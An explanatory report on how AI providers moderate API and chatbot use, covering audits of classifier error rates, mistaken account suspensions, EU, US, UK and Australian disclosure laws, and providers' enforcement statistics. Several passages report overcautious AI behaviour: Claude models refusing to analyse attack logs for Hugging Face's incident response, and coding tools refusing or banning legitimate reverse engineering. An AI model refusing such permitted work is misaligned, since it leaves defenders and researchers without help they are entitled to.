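Another early audit, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, the connections through which a GPT exchanges data with outside services. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and several collected sensitive information such as passwords, which OpenAI prohibits. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. A classifier for hate or violence would not detect any of this, because a request for a password contains neither.

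### Whom moderation tools get wrong

OpenAI screens GPTs largely with the technology behind its moderation endpoint, which outsiders can test directly. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested the endpoint in 2024 for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). They also tested tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Perspective API, a Google-owned service that news sites use to screen comments. The Microsoft tool, Azure Content Moderator, is separate from the filter on Azure's OpenAI models.

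The researchers used four collections of text already labelled as hateful or harmless, in roughly equal numbers. The table gives the error rates for two of them, one containing long comments with explicit hate speech and the other focusing on stereotypes and implied insults.

| Tool | Explicit: harmless text flagged | Explicit: hate missed | Implied: harmless text flagged | Implied: hate missed |
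|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's tool missed very little explicit hate, but only because it also flagged most of the harmless comments. OpenAI's missed more than half of the implied hate. Some of these errors come from the threshold for flagging, since the tools often ranked texts by hatefulness more accurately than they flagged them. Developers can fix those errors by adjusting the threshold.

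Errors also affected some groups more than others. In one test, Google's tool flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless sentences, so a pupil could hardly have used a homework helper with that filter to study Jewish history. A language model wrote some of the sentences in this collection, and Hartmann and colleagues advise caution about results based on the collection.

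They also measured how well each tool separated hateful from harmless text about each group, on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. On the long comments, OpenAI's tool scored 87% for text about Latinx people, 73% for Black people and 72% for LGBTQIA+ people. But on a collection of shorter posts, it scored 95% for text about LGBTQIA+ people, its best score for any group. So the group a tool serves worst can change with the kind of text, and a developer can't assume that an audit's scores will hold for its own users.

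All five tools missed coded hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or using a slur that their own community had reclaimed.

Newer systems still struggle with reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems (four general-purpose language models, four systems built for moderation and Perspective API) on uses of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled each use. No system reliably agreed with their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Whether a system was designed for moderation made little difference. Chance and Chang argue that giving a model better definitions won't solve this, because the same word can be friendly or hateful depending on who says it to whom. An API provider usually knows even less about the speaker and audience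 than a social network does.

Most of these audits use collections with far more hate than ordinary traffic. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes tests of open-source classifiers and Perspective API on tweets in several languages. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful, such as tweets with swearing. The classifiers were more useful for deciding what people should read first, since the top 3.2% of tweets contained about half of all the hateful ones. That supports sending flags to a reviewer before punishing anyone.

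There is little evidence on smaller languages and dialects. *SITO* (2026) audited Tuteliq, a commercial tool for detecting fraud and child exploitation. The audit, commissioned by ImproveIT Solutions, covered English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Tuteliq's published documentation described a different version of the model and acknowledged that nobody had measured how often it flagged harmless text.

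None of this tests the classifiers that OpenAI or Anthropic use to find hackers and people working on biological weapons. Outsiders can query a moderation tool as often as they like, but a provider's internal abuse monitoring doesn't return scores to the people it monitors.

### Twenty reports and one reply

Providers also rely on people to report what the software misses. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI handles such reports. Posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, its researchers opened a ChatGPT account and had two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. They reported the 20 answers they considered most harmful through OpenAI's form for users in the EU. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they received one reply in two weeks. It arrived after seven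 days and didn't identify which report it was about.

The test covered ChatGPT, not an outside application. All 20 reports came from one account and two conversations, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 independent trials would be. OpenAI may have read reports it didn't answer, but a child or parent who gets no reply can't tell whether anyone has read theirs. The homework helper's pupils are in an even weaker position because their complaints would normally go to the developer.

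### Accounts suspended by mistake in June 2026

Most evidence of wrongful punishment comes from individual stories, most of them about people's own accounts on ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These stories can show that a provider's enforcement makes mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about enforcement against developers who have their own customers.

OpenAI has confirmed one large error. On 5 June 2026, it wrote on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's timestamped copy of the log, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 and declared its services recovered at 16:09, but its staff were still finding more affected users at 21:19. They closed the incident the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began. Pingoru (2026), another site that tracks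 outages, listed the Codex API among the affected services, so some developers' tools may have stopped working too. OpenAI's log doesn't include the cause or the number of accounts suspended.

At least one user claimed that OpenAI had missed them. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a computer science student wrote that the company banned their account at 17:53 UTC on 5 June and ignored their appeals for days. The ban came after OpenAI first declared the problem over. The student may have been one of the users OpenAI was slow to find, or may have lost the account for an unrelated and perhaps valid reason.

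More complaints followed on 25 June. This time OpenAI confirmed only a billing error, and its notice, *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), doesn't mention suspensions. But users on its forum said they had lost their accounts. One, a paying customer for more than three years, said in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions* that every appeal had produced an automated refusal. Another, in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, quoted an email in which OpenAI admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and apologised. If the email is genuine, OpenAI made at least one mistake that its public notice left out, but the email doesn't establish that many accounts were wrongly deactivated.

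### A researcher banned over his own television

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who posts as @log4j, giving "Cyber Abuse" as the reason. Two days earlier, he had published a description of how he took apart the software on his own Samsung television. He also lost about $500 in credit because of the ban, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. He said he had never used OpenAI's services to look for malicious exploits.

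OpenAI restored the account on 3 November. The researcher published an email in which the company apologised for incorrectly deactivating his access. The email did not mention reverse engineering, so his belief that this caused the ban is plausible but unconfirmed.

On 26 October, an OpenAI employee known as roon had written on social media that such blocks were mostly accidental because the boundary is hard to draw, that Codex had never prohibited reverse engineering, and that OpenAI was working on a fix. An employee's post carries less weight than a written policy, but together with the apology it makes this one of the better-documented false positives.

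Other users may have been banned in the same way. The first reports of similar Codex bans date from 12 October, according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, a summary of Koebler's *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (2026), an investigation by the news site 404 Media. Users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, described refusals but no bans. Some researchers have responded by switching to models they can run on their own computers, where no provider monitors them. Each mistaken ban may therefore also reduce how much the provider can see of how people use AI for security work.

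Refusals can also delay defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Claude models. 新智元 reported that the models' safeguards misclassified the attack logs as an attack and refused many requests. Hugging Face instead ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions.

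### The closures of November 2026

Another wave of complaints about account closures began on 7 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described unverified reports from several kinds of customer, including subscribers who paid $200 a month. Most said they had received no email and learned of the closure when they tried to log in. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) described others who said OpenAI had rejected their appeals within minutes. One affected subscriber was reportedly enrolled in OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists.

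OpenAI's support account replied that it couldn't discuss individual cases on a public forum and told people to appeal through the link or form. The company did not explain the account closures or publish a total, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026).

第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reported, without giving a source, that an automated system had selected accounts in batches for closure. It also reported that the closures mainly affected people who shared payment cards or devices, resold API credit or were suspected of using OpenAI's models to train other models. Some users said they had done nothing wrong and that the system had linked them to a banned account.

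If that description is roughly right, many of the closures were probably justified, since OpenAI prohibits reselling access. The complaints from ordinary users could also be true, because family members or colleagues may share a card or computer for innocent reasons. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many of the closures were justified. Counting angry posts doesn't help, because a reseller who has lost 50 accounts has as much reason to complain as an innocent customer.

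Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in half a year, which suggests that only a small part of the problem reaches the news. That number excludes innocent people who didn't appeal or who lost their appeals, and it may include some guilty people whom Anthropic gave a second chance.

### The traffic outsiders never see

The Madrid researchers could find GPTs to test because OpenAI's store has a search box. There is no public list of the applications that run on OpenAI's API, so nobody outside the company can draw a fair sample of them. A researcher could test the homework helper after hearing about it, but a study built that way would heavily over-represent popular or notorious products.

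Testing an application also shows how it responds to a given request, but not how prevalent such requests are in actual use. Suppose a homework GPT writes a whole essay whenever a pupil asks for one. It would fail the Madrid test whether 0.1% or 50% of its requests were for essays.

A prohibited answer proves that the filters let something through, but the provider may still have flagged the conversation later through abuse monitoring, without telling the tester. The AI girlfriends are stronger evidence of weak enforcement. Researchers had publicly described them in 2024, and Rodriguez and colleagues could still find them with a one-word search, so OpenAI had either missed them or decided not to act.

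The public cases give only a minimum count of mistaken suspensions. Mistakes involving third-party applications may be the least visible, because a company that complains in public also tells its customers that it was suspected of breaking the rules. A tutoring company that OpenAI cuts off for an afternoon, for example, can instead tell parents that its website was down.

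## What does the law require providers to publish?

No law in force in December 2026 clearly requires a provider to publish how often its API monitoring makes mistakes. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest, because it requires many online services to publish error figures for their automated moderation. But the Act covers services that carry other people's content, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes a model that writes its own answers. Newer AI laws clearly cover models sold through an API, but they focus on catastrophic risks and require little disclosure about everyday enforcement.

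### What the Digital Services Act covers

The Act applies to "intermediary services", which carry or store information for other people. One kind is a hosting service, which stores information that customers provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes this information available to the public at the customer's request. *Who does the DSA apply to?*, guidance from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists cloud providers, social media and app stores as examples of hosting.

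Under Article 15, intermediary services must report publicly on their content moderation at least once a year. The report must describe any automated tools, their purposes and their safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 24 adds duties for online platforms, such as counting the disputes that users take to outside settlement bodies. Both articles have applied in full since February 2024.

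Small firms are exempt from Article 15 unless they run a very large platform. A firm counts as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, so the homework company would probably not have to publish anything even if it counted as an intermediary.

### GPTs fit the definition better than an API does

Someone who builds a GPT writes its instructions, may upload files, and expects OpenAI to store all this until they delete it. Once they publish the GPT, any registered ChatGPT user can find it. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that public GPTs therefore meet the definition of an online platform. Even a GPT that hardly anyone opens can qualify, because the test is whether people can easily reach it. OpenAI appears to accept at least part of this argument. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*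 includes GPTs, but not the API, among the services it reports on.

An API is very unlikely to be an online platform. The developer, not OpenAI, shows the homework helper to the public on its own website. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, say that cloud services acting as infrastructure for someone else's application don't themselves disseminate its contents.

The API could still be a hosting service, and then Article 15 would apply. Some developers upload textbooks or save conversations with the provider for the model to use later, much as they would use any other cloud storage. Lorente and Gardhouse argue similarly that ChatGPT users implicitly ask OpenAI to store their messages, because a conversation can't continue without the earlier ones.

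But many API requests involve no storage that the customer wants. The developer sends a question, receives an answer and keeps its own copy. The provider keeps abuse monitoring logs for its own purposes, and customers with zero data retention have arranged to avoid them.

Liability is also uncertain here because the provider's own model writes the answer. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) points out that this could put the company in the same category as a publisher. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that even ChatGPT fits any of the Act's categories.

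Most plausibly, the provider hosts the files that a developer stores with it but not every request that passes through. Article 15 would then cover the removal of an illegal file but not most filtering and abuse monitoring. Even if a court treated the whole API as hosting, Article 15 would cover the filtering of a pupil's question but arguably not of the model's reply, because the Act defines content moderation as action against information that the service's customers provide.

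The answer also affects whether a provider has to give a suspended developer reasons, since the Act generally puts that duty on hosting services.

### The standard templates

"Accuracy" can be misleading. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out that accuracy in the literal sense, the share of all decisions that are correct, is unsuitable when one kind of content is much rarer than the other. In the invented batch of 1,000 requests used earlier to explain precision and recall, the classifier judged 935 correctly, so its accuracy was 93.5%. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 90% on that batch, and 99.9% if only one request in 1,000 broke the rules.

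The European Commission, the EU's executive, has since required more specific figures. Services have had to use the templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) since July 2025. They must report:

- accuracy, precision and recall, with separate rows for each classifier or other moderation system;
- how many measures they took entirely by automated means, and how many without them;
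- how many accounts they suspended or closed on their own initiative, by type of violation;
- a measure of users' exposure to prohibited content, such as its share of all views.

Online platforms must also report complaints about account suspensions and how many of those suspensions they reversed. For GPT builders, this would show how often appeals succeed.

The exposure measure comes from social media, where one post can have a million readers. In a private chat, each answer usually has one reader, so the same measure would be close to prevalence.

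The templates still leave many choices to the company. They require accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but removed content alone isn't enough to calculate recall. The regulation sets no minimum sample size and doesn't specify who decides whether an item really broke the rules. The company explains its method in a text box limited to 5,000 characters. The false positive rate is optional, so a service could comply without revealing how many permitted items it blocks.

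A report is incomplete if the company leaves out part of a template without a specific and objective reason. Reports for 2026 are due by the end of February 2027 and must stay public for at least five years.

### Stricter rules for ChatGPT from January 2027

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users there in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The additional duties are not yet in force, as OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

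OpenAI will have to report every six months instead of every year, assess the systemic risks of its service, and pay for an annual independent audit. The audit must also cover Article 15, so an outside auditor will have to examine OpenAI's error figures. OpenAI must send its risk assessments and audit reports to regulators and later publish them, but it can remove confidential information from the public versions.

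It is unclear how much of this will apply to third-party applications. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They argue that ordinary chat might count as a system related to search, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. The same argument could be made about GPTs, but it would be much harder to justify for a homework helper on somebody else's website.

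The designation could benefit researchers more than the public. Researchers whom regulators approve will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks and how well OpenAI reduces them. If GPTs are included, researchers might get a proper sample of them instead of relying on store searches for keywords such as "girlfriend".

Very large platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. The templates don't require this of search engines, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and not a platform. OpenAI could therefore report a respectable overall score for a classifier that worked well in English and badly in Maltese. Lorente and Gardhouse would have designated ChatGPT as both. However, the number of people who use GPTs is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether GPTs alone would pass the 45 million threshold.

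Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, supervises OpenAI's compliance with its ordinary duties because the company's EU business is based in Ireland. The European Commission will enforce the additional duties. Before January, the Act does not require an independent audit of OpenAI's published error figures.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, so the argument about hosting doesn't affect whether it applies. It covers a model whether its maker sells access through an API or offers it as a download. The duties for these models took effect in August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines in August 2026.

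Most of the required information is for regulators and developers, not the public. The model's maker must keep technical documentation that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can request. The maker must also give developers its acceptable use policy and information about the model's abilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training data, which doesn't cover monitoring.

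Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Filtering a model's inputs and outputs is one possible safeguard under the code. Companies should also keep monitoring a model after release, and the suggested methods include privacy-preserving logs and collecting information about breaches of use restrictions. The company sends its detailed safety report to the AI Office. It publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore tell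 the AI Office how many requests about biological weapons its classifier misses without publishing the number.

Regulating the model also leaves out much of what happens in an application. Verfassungsblog uses the example of chatbots that encourage self-harm. The developer of the model can test how the model answers questions about suicide and improve its filters, but warnings to users or calls to emergency services have to come from the application. For the homework helper, the application's developer makes those decisions, and the model's safety report wouldn't describe them.

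### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Offering a model to other companies through an API counts as deploying it.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and summarizes their risk assessments. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or their own security. These rules do not require them to publish precision, recall or the number of suspended accounts.

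California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A teddy bear that explains sexual fetishes to a child falls far below this threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. These reports are confidential, but the office will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

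New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments brought it close to California's law. Like California's, it requires developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident to the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state's law requires providers to publish how often they wrongly suspend customers, such as a tutoring company.

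### The UK and Australia

The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers search services and services where users can encounter each other's content. Ofcom, the regulator, has said this can include a chatbot that searches several websites or lets users share chatbots they have made. ChatGPT's search and its GPT store therefore probably fall within the Act, but an API alone probably doesn't. A developer using the API may have its own duties, for example if the homework company lets pupils post their conversations for others to read. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the rules on illegal content to chatbots the Act did not already cover.

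The Online Safety Act's main duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and those on protecting children in July 2025. Services must publicly explain what "proactive technology" they use to find prohibited content and how it works. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* lists classifiers, reasoning models and matching files against known material. It gives no error rates, and the duty to explain the technology doesn't require any. Ofcom can demand internal information from any service the Act covers. It can order only services on its register of large or high-risk services to publish transparency reports, but it decides what those reports must contain and could require error rates.

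Australia's Online Safety Act covers applications more directly. Its category of "designated internet services" includes many websites and apps that give people access to AI-generated material. An industry standard in force since December 2024 places specific duties on generative AI services with a high risk of producing illegal material. Companies that supply models for businesses to build into their own products appear to fall into an "enterprise" category with lighter duties, so the developer would have more duties than the provider.

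Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order a service to explain how it protects users, and can publish what it learns. In October 2025, it sent such orders to four companies that make AI companions, including Character.AI. These orders are a good way to get information about a particular application, but the public sees only what the regulator chooses to release. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* describes the company's automated tools in general terms, again without error rates, and tells users they can complain directly to eSafety.

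### Voluntary reporting

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting scheme for companies that follow the Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023. The scheme opened in February 2025. Companies describe in a questionnaire, among other things, how they look for misuse and incidents after releasing a system, and the OECD publishes their answers.

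The OECD's questions are closer to the subject of API monitoring than anything in California's law. But a company can answer in general terms without giving any figures, and the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true. Participation is also voluntary, so a provider with embarrassing results can decline to participate.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers led by Stanford University, scores companies on what they disclose. The criteria in its first edition, in 2023, included whether a company explained how it enforces its usage policy, gave users reasons for enforcement actions, and let them appeal. The researchers can't require companies to publish anything, though a low score may embarrass a company.

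| Law or scheme | Does it reach applications built through an API? | What the public gets about automated tools | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Disputed for APIs; probably covers public GPTs | Accuracy, precision, recall and a description of the method | National regulators; also the Commission and auditors for very large services |
| EU AI Act | Covers the model, not the finished application | No error figures; sometimes a summary of the safety report | AI Office |
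| California's SB 53 | Covers the model, for catastrophic risks | Safety framework and risk summary | Attorney general; emergency services office receives incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Covers the model, for catastrophic risks | Safety framework and risk summary | Attorney general and a new state office |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covers some applications, probably not the API alone | Description of the technology; more if Ofcom orders a transparency report | Ofcom |
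| Australian Online Safety Act | Covers many applications; lighter duties likely for model suppliers | Whatever eSafety publishes from companies' answers | eSafety Commissioner |
| OECD scheme for the Hiroshima Process | Covers whatever the company chooses to describe | Written answers about misuse monitoring | Nobody verifies the answers |

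## What do providers publish now?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all describe how they look for misuse. None of them appears to publish how many outside developers it has suspended, or how often its API monitoring makes mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some large enforcement figures, but these either leave out the API or don't separate developers from other users.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
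|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods named | Classifiers, reasoning models, file matching, blocklists, human review | Classifiers built from Claude models, file matching, human review | Classifiers, prompt logging, employee review | Classifiers, scores for patterns of use, AI and human review | Classifiers, with human review for some models |
| Enforcement actions | EU data for some services | 11.4 million banned accounts in six months | None for Gemini as of 2025 | Apparently none for Azure | None for Bedrock as of 2025 |
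| Developers or applications affected | No figure | No separate figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Errors | EU template asks for them, but not for the API | EU template asks for them, for some Claude.ai features | Apparently none for Gemini | Apparently none for Azure | Apparently none for Bedrock |
| Appeals | EU data for some services | 398,000 appeals, 42,000 bans overturned | Apparently none for Gemini | Apparently none for Azure | Apparently none for Bedrock |
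| API traffic included? | Not in EU data; unclear in child safety figures | Apparently in bans; not in EU data | No figures to include it in | No figures to include it in | No figures to include it in |

### OpenAI's reports under EU law

OpenAI has published two reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, one for most of 2024 and one for 2025. Each has a short written document and separate data files, and covers only the EU.

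OpenAI's 2025 report covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs and the video generator Sora 1. It also covers posts removed from the forum where developers discuss their applications, but it doesn't cover the API. Suppose OpenAI shut down a European company's homework helper for showing pupils something violent. The removal should appear in the data if the helper were a GPT, but it wouldn't if the helper ran on the API.

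The 2024 report had a similar scope but also covered an invitation-only forum for experts and students. For ChatGPT, it covered accounts that OpenAI closed over prohibited content and moderation of particular features, such as shared conversations. A refusal by ChatGPT to answer a question doesn't count as enforcement.

In the letter accompanying its 2025 data, OpenAI explains that it may take several actions over one piece of content and counts each separately, so hiding a GPT and closing its builder's account counts as two. It also counts warnings as suspensions of service. If OpenAI warned 900 people and cut off another 100, the data would show 1,000 suspensions, ten times the number of people who lost service.

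OpenAI sorts complaints from the public by what the complainant alleged, even if its reviewers found a different violation or none. Its count of scam complaints can therefore include suspected scams that reviewers did not confirm.

The response times can also mislead. For each broad category of complaint, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by volume. If a category had two subcategories, one with 1,000 complaints and a median of one hour and the other with two complaints and a median of 99 hours, its reported time would be 50 hours, even though OpenAI had dealt with about half of the complaints within an hour.

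OpenAI received no orders from EU governments under the Act in either period, so the enforcement in these reports comes from its own checks and from complaints.

### A 42% improvement on an unknown score

The written part of OpenAI's 2024 report includes the section on accuracy and possible errors that the Act requires, but that section contains no error rate. Its only performance figure is the 42% improvement in the public moderation model, measured by "area under precision recall curve".

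This measure summarises how a classifier performs across all thresholds. Each threshold gives a precision and a recall, and plotting these pairs produces a curve. The measure is the area under that curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. If OpenAI means that the area grew by 42%, the old model scored at most about 0.70, because the new one can't exceed 1. The score could have risen from 0.50 to 0.71, which would still be mediocre, or from 0.65 to 0.92, which would be good.

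Neither result would be enough to work out how many permitted GPTs OpenAI removes by mistake. That number depends on the threshold OpenAI chose and on what people submit, and the 42% comes from an internal test. OpenAI also screens GPTs with a specially trained version of the model, which may perform better or worse than the public one.

OpenAI probably has the data to publish more. It wrote in the same report that human raters periodically check the systems' output for accuracy. If they check a fair sample of the GPTs that its software removes, OpenAI can calculate what share of those removals were correct.

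The 2025 letter contains even less about accuracy. In its two sentences on automated tools, OpenAI says that it uses both software and people and has safeguards against mistakes. The detail belongs in the EU's standard template, but even a carefully completed template would cover only the services in the report, so developers of API applications would learn nothing about the checks on their own traffic.

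### Anthropic's 11.4 million banned accounts

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. The earliest figures below come from its *Platform Security* page (2025), and the rest come from later versions of that page.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
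| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Many of the people Anthropic bans may not have done anything dangerous. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for violations of its terms of service, and for being created in a country where it doesn't offer its products. A total of banned accounts would therefore include a student who signed up from one of those countries to get help with physics, counted the same as someone writing ransomware.

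It is also unclear whether the periods are comparable. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced the figures by describing enforcement against people who had broken its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its regional restrictions. Anthropic may have begun counting more kinds of ban, or it may only have described the existing count more fully. The wording had already changed before the number of bans rose almost eightfold in 2026, and Anthropic doesn't explain that rise on its page. Much of the rise could have come from a few groups opening accounts automatically, or from a tougher policy on location.

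The mention of commercial terms suggests that the total includes API customers, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. It is also unclear what counts as one account. Belo, the company whose 60 employees lost access to Claude in April 2026, could be in the total as one ban or as more than 60. It might be missing if Anthropic counts temporary suspensions separately from bans.

The appeals data is the closest thing to an error rate that any of the five companies publishes for its customers as a whole, but it is a poor guide to the total number of mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000 of 11.4 million bans, or about 0.4%. That would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned person had appealed and won, and there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. If the people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million mistaken bans.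 That is probably far too high, because someone who opened 500 accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal each ban.

The success rate of appeals also more than tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to give people another chance.

Anthropic's separate *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only those parts of Claude.ai, its own chatbot, that it considers subject to the Act. The written overview doesn't list these parts, though web search is evidently one, since Anthropic has its search provider block prohibited web addresses. Anthropic says that the EU's template isn't always suitable for a service like Claude.ai and that it filled in what was applicable and "reasonably practicable".

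The overview is more useful on methods. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, each either instructed or specially trained to recognise one type of violation. Several can monitor the same conversation at once for different kinds of harm.

### What a child safety report counts

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Companies and the public use the CyberTipline to report suspected child exploitation to NCMEC, the American child protection body.

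In its notes to an earlier edition, OpenAI explained that it may send several reports about one person or image, for instance if the same picture turns up in different accounts. The figures therefore do not show the number of offenders or distinct images. OpenAI also counts follow-up reports, which it sends when it has more information about a serious case. The reported content includes requests for abuse material as well as uploads, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025).

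| Period | OpenAI's reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The number of reports rose 79-fold between the first two periods, while the amount of content rose 23-fold. An average report covered three or four pieces of content in 2024 and has covered about one since then. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed how it groups material, so the rise in reports exaggerates the rise in what it found. The 23-fold rise in content is still very large, but better detection, new features and more users could all have contributed. Between 2025 and 2026, both figures rose by about 69%.

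OpenAI doesn't split these totals between ChatGPT and the API. Some of the reports probably come from third-party applications, since OpenAI keeps suspected abuse images even from API customers with zero data retention. But an outsider can't tell whether those applications account for 1% of the reports or 40%.

Anthropic's figures are smaller but come with a partial breakdown. Most of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 came from matching known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images, and 193 concerned other dangers such as grooming or trafficking. These categories total 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't account for the remaining 254.

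The breakdown is useful because the methods make different kinds of mistakes. Matching an image against a database of known files should produce few false alarms, whereas a classifier's verdict on a new image is a guess. But Anthropic doesn't disclose how many reports from either method were wrong. It also switched from counting pieces of content (613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second) to counting reports, so dividing 15,079 reports by 5,005 pieces wouldn't give a reliable growth rate.

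OpenAI made over eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The companies have different numbers of users and different image features, and may not count in the same way, so the ratio doesn't measure how dangerous their services are or how good their detection is. Google is hard to compare with either company because it publishes its reports to NCMEC without specifying how many relate to AI, as Ars Technica noted.

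### Threat reports and government requests

Anthropic also publishes case studies of people who misused its models. It lists two general collections, from March and August 2025, and a report on what it calls the first known cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish similar accounts.

A good case study can show how an attacker behaved and what gave them away, which a total like 11.4 million can't. It can also help other companies recognise the same attacker. But the provider chooses which cases to publish, and it can't write about operations it never noticed. Ten case studies in a year could mean a provider caught ten out of ten serious operations or ten out of 1,000. Case studies also tend to involve spies and organised criminals. A provider is unlikely to write one about a homework helper that gave a child bad advice, or about a tutoring company it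 suspended by mistake.

OpenAI also counts government requests for user data worldwide. In the first half of 2026, it received 620 requests for information such as account details, 146 for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests. These figures don't include cases in which OpenAI contacted the police about a threat found by its own monitoring.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

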